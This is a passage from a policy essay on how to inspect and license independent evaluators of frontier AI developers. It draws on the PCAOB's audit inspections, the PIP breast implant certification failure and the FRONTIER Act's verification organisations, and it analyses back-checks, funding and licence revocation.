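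Any firm that audits a listed company must register with the PCAOB and follow its auditing standards, which need SEC approval. Registration is a fairly light check, and most of the oversight comes from inspections. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and ask whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

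The PCAOB publishes those findings without naming the clients, but it publishes criticism of a firm's internal quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. Unlike a simple fine, this gives firms a reason to fix the problem.

The PCAOB can also fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing, and revoke a firm's registration, subject to SEC review. In 2024, it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million for widespread cheating on internal training exams.

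The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members and approves its budget. Exactly two members must be accountants. All five work full-time, and they may not take money from an accounting firm, apart from fixed retirement payments. An accountant who chairs the board must have stopped practising at least five years earlier, whereas a broker can become a public governor at FINRA after a one-year gap.

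### Whether inspections improved audits

PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 29% of the audits they reviewed in 2020, 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence, though the client's accounts may still be correct. These figures are weak evidence of whether inspections work, because a rising rate could mean worse audits, stricter inspectors or a riskier sample.

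Foreign auditors provide a better comparison. Many of them audit companies listed in the US, but some governments refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect them. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began, so long-standing differences between the two groups are a less likely explanation.

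China blocked PCAOB inspections until 2022. When inspectors then reviewed eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, they found serious deficiencies in seven. That rate was much higher than the 40% across all firms that year, although eight audits are far too few for a precise estimate and the inspectors didn't choose them at random.

Auditors also seem to respond to specific criticism. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's work on clients' financial controls, the firm later issued more negative opinions about those controls and charged higher fees. Many of these opinions went to clients whose accounts did contain errors, so the firm was not issuing them merely to please its inspectors.

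Inspections can also drive out weak auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms. They tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. The American audit market could lose 600 firms and still function, but frontier AI has too few evaluators to withstand a loss of that size.

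These studies are reasonably good evidence that inspection makes auditors more careful, but weaker evidence that it prevents fraud, because none of them measured how much fraud was prevented. They also come from financial auditing, where there are agreed accounting rules, so an inspector can usually say what the auditor should have done.

### The PCAOB after 2025

In 2025, House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC through a budget bill. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the fast-track procedure, and it was dropped. The SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, then asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left in July. In January 2026, the SEC named a retired Ernst & Young partner as chair, along with three other new members. It also approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, roughly 9% below the previous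 year's.

The SEC now routinely replaces the PCAOB's board. It also replaced the whole board in 2017–18 and all but one member in 2021, both times after a new president took office. It can do this because the Supreme Court ruled in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that the SEC may dismiss members without showing cause.

The PCAOB is therefore well protected from the firms it inspects but vulnerable to political pressure. Auditors can't withhold its funding because the fee is compulsory, but a president who wants lighter regulation can appoint SEC commissioners who will cut its budget and choose a more lenient board. An AI equivalent would have the same weakness unless the law set minimums for its budget and number of inspections.

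### The PIP breast implants

A competent, officially approved evaluator can still miss a simple fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women, and from about 2001 it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system throughout. TÜV Rheinland was a "notified body", a private certifier that a national authority approves and that the manufacturer chooses and pays.

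TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the industrial gel from the certifier. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures.

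Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud or softened its findings to keep PIP's fees. An inspector who reviewed TÜV Rheinland's files would have found that it had mostly done what the rules required. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland the same year, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

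Someone might have exposed PIP cheaply by comparing its purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold, or by buying a finished implant and testing its contents. An AI evaluator could similarly check whether a developer is selling the same version of a model that it submitted for testing, by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers.

The EU tightened its rules in 2013 and replaced them with the Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in 2021. Certifiers, known as notified bodies, must now make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of the product. Experts from the European Commission and other countries join the national authority in deciding whether to approve a certifier, so one lenient country can't approve it alone. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once, and a certifier must tell the others if a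 manufacturer withdraws before a decision, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient certifier. But manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier.

### The FRONTIER Act

Several AI laws and bills now copy parts of these systems. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license independent verification organisations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two House committees on 23 July.

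One of the bill's two kinds of evaluation is a yearly audit of whether developers have followed their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor, who would need relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could own a stake in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

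Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is an improvement on Google's plan, which would let the company address the findings first. The developer would then have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

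To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, report where its money came from, and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan was misleading, if the IVO lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

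This last rule counters the usual pressure to please a client, but it may overcorrect. An IVO could protect its licence by listing every weakness it could think of, and the developer would struggle to tell which mattered. The standard is also vague. Protection is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest evaluators could disagree completely about whether they do. An inspector could therefore check whether an IVO had followed its plan, but not easily whether it had reached the right answer.

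The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. The argument for this protection is that a 20-person evaluator could never pay for a disaster, and the threat of ruin might keep good people out of the field. But it leaves the licence as the main thing an evaluator can lose. Brundage and colleagues want to make legal protection depend on following good practice, without leaving a gap in liability.

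CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, its first endorsement of a federal audit mandate. A mandate is less of a burden for a company that already lets evaluators in, and it would bind competitors that don't.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on IVOs, sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), that clause targeted laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

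PCAOB inspectors can fault an auditor because everyone knows which standards the audit had to meet. AI safety audits lack such standards, so a licensed IVO may end up grading each developer against a framework that the developer wrote. In September, ARI (2026) and dozens of other signatories asked the Senate for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), but would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Developers would no longer choose their evaluators, and the evaluators would not need licences, but they would be exposed to the politics that have already unsettled the government's testing centre.

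### States and the EU

Connecticut's IVO pilot is law, but California's position is less clear. The AI Frontiers essay on referees listed SB 813 among the bills that failed this session, but Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reported on 28 October that California had enacted it. The two accounts may describe different versions of the bill. The first version would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Under the law that Transparency Coalition describes, a state agency is to convene working groups to write standards for IVOs.

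A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. A register identifies who is working and gives the state a registration it can revoke, but it is little evidence of quality until someone inspects the work. Illinois now requires annual independent audits, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing that could lead to a bill in early 2027.

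Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, but the code has no licensing, and the developer decides who qualifies. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The AI Act also lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which could provide a check on the developer's chosen evaluator.

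| Scheme | Who selects and pays the evaluator | Who licenses and checks it | Conflict rules | Legal benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audit | The company pays; its independent directors select | PCAOB registers and inspects, under the SEC | No shares in the client; limits on other services; lead partner rotates | None, because listed companies must have an audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer | Under Secretary licenses and can order repeat assessments | Must show independence from the AI industry and report funding | No new state audit rules |
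| Connecticut pilot | Developer, typically | The state | Terms of the state licence | Help in court |
| California SB 813, first version | Developer | State attorney general | Must show independence from the AI industry | Shield from some lawsuits |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Nobody licenses it; the Commission can test the model | Must be independent; developer applies the criteria | Easier to show compliance with the AI Act |

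In every scheme in the table, the company being evaluated pays the evaluator, and in the AI schemes it also chooses the evaluator. The schemes rely on licences and inspections to offset this conflict of interest, but only the PCAOB has inspectors who routinely re-examine completed work.

### The proposed "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues want to fill this gap with a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would offer different tiers and specialities, so an evaluator might qualify to test cyberattack skills but not biological ones.

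They also propose four "assurance levels" to show how much an audit can prove. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second involves more private information and a review of the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Labels like these might have helped PIP's customers, who could not have known that the certificate was based on announced visits and the company's own paperwork.

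The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, all of which might one day need accreditation under the system it proposes. These contributors know the work well, but they could favour requirements that their own organisations already meet. The paper notes that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer.

The proposed body is also supposed to move as fast as the private sector, but the PCAOB is much slower. It began consulting on a new quality-control standard in December 2019, adopted it in May 2024, and then postponed its effective date to December 2026. If an AI body took seven years to bring a standard into effect, the models it was written for would no longer be in use. The body could keep its formal standards short and general, and let staff update the technical methods every few months, with an automatic expiry date for each method.

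Funding is the easier problem. Suppose six developers each receive two reports a year, and the body repeats three of the twelve at $600,000 each. With 15 staff at $1 million each a year, the total is $16.8 million, or $2.8 million per developer. That is less than 0.2% of the lowest average annual revenue that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A compulsory fee would work, as it does for the PCAOB. But the July bill lets the Under Secretary charge developers only for the cost of registering them, so Congress would have to fund the oversight of IVOs another way.

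Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers start paying now for public assessments of auditors' work. Investors and insurers would be good funders because they lose money when an audit is wrong. Voluntary payments from AI companies would be a mistake, though, because the assessor would then depend on the same companies as the auditors it assesses.

The body that inspects evaluators also needs oversight. The SEC oversees the PCAOB, and its record shows the danger of giving one political body all the control. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would add a useful second reviewer, the Government Accountability Office, which would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The office could also review a sample of the inspector's files. Another layer of oversight would add little,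 but publishing every inspection result, with the dangerous details removed, would let outsiders check for leniency themselves.

### Repeating tests as back-checks

The July bill would let the Under Secretary order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Of the AI proposals, this comes closest to Gujarat's back-checks. Reproducing a result means running the same test on the same model, which can show that an evaluator misreported. Validating it may mean using a different test, which can find risks the first evaluator missed, but if the two results disagreed, that would not show that anyone had lied.

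A repeat test will rarely match the original exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an evaluator reports dangerous behaviour in 10 of 500 runs, or 2%. If a second tester finds it in 15 of 500, or 3%, chance could easily explain the difference. If the second tester finds it in 30, or 6%, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons. A single repeat test can therefore catch gross misreporting but not small misstatements.

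A slight downward bias in an evaluator's figures would show up across many evaluations. If an honest evaluator's figure is equally likely to fall above or below the back-check, it should be lower in about five of ten comparisons. The chance of its being lower in nine or more is about 1%. An inspector should therefore keep each evaluator's results over several years, even when no single gap looks suspicious.

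The comparison is fair only if the second tester has the same version of the model, the same access and the same computing budget. The July bill requires developers and IVOs to keep reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not expressly require the developer to keep the model version the IVO tested. Congress could add that requirement in one sentence, and it should also specify who repeats the test. The current text apparently allows the same IVO to check its own work, or the developer to choose the second IVO.

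Back-checks also can't correct for a bad test, because two evaluators who run the same flawed test will agree with each other, as two of PIP's announced visits would have. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, so the inspector needs some money for tests that the first evaluator did not choose.

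### Revoking a licence when evaluators are scarce

A regulator can credibly threaten to close an evaluator only if the evaluator's clients can switch to another one. In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small accounting firm, over what it called a massive fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. Hundreds of companies had to find new auditors, but other firms were available to take them on.

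In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping wealthy clients evade taxes. Prosecutors charged it with conspiracy but agreed to drop the case if it paid $456 million and met other conditions. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier, and officials worried that losing KPMG too would leave the world's largest companies with only three big auditors.

Frontier AI looks much more like the KPMG case. Suppose six developers need an IVO, and four licensed IVOs can each handle two. Losing one IVO leaves capacity for six developers, provided that none of the remaining IVOs has a conflict of interest. If the regulator revokes a second licence, two developers will have no IVO. Under the July bill, a developer without an IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the text sets no grace period for developers whose IVO loses its licence. A three-month gap could cost a developer $90 million. The regulator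 would surely hesitate to revoke the second licence, and the IVO would be aware of that reluctance.

Because there are only a few hundred specialists, setting entry requirements too high is also risky. The EU had this problem with medical devices, where certifiers had received 8,120 applications under the stricter rules by October 2022 but had issued only 1,990 certificates. Lawmakers then postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 so that hospitals would not run out of devices. The AI bill avoids part of this problem by starting the compliance period only after the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO that can take on a client, but a single such IVO would start the period for every top-tier developer.

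Smaller penalties would be easier to use. A regulator could bar the lead assessor who signed a bad report, stop an IVO from taking new clients, or remove only its permission to test for one kind of risk. It could also put an outside monitor in the firm for a year. A rule that let honest staff move to another IVO with their clearances intact would preserve most of the capacity when a firm closed, because that capacity depends on the staff's skills.

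The government could also keep a small team that could take over one developer's evaluation at short notice. At Thomas's benchmark, 20 people would cost about $20 million a year. They could spend the rest of their time running back-checks, which would keep their skills current. The team is probably worth the money, because the threat to revoke a licence isn't believable without a spare evaluator.
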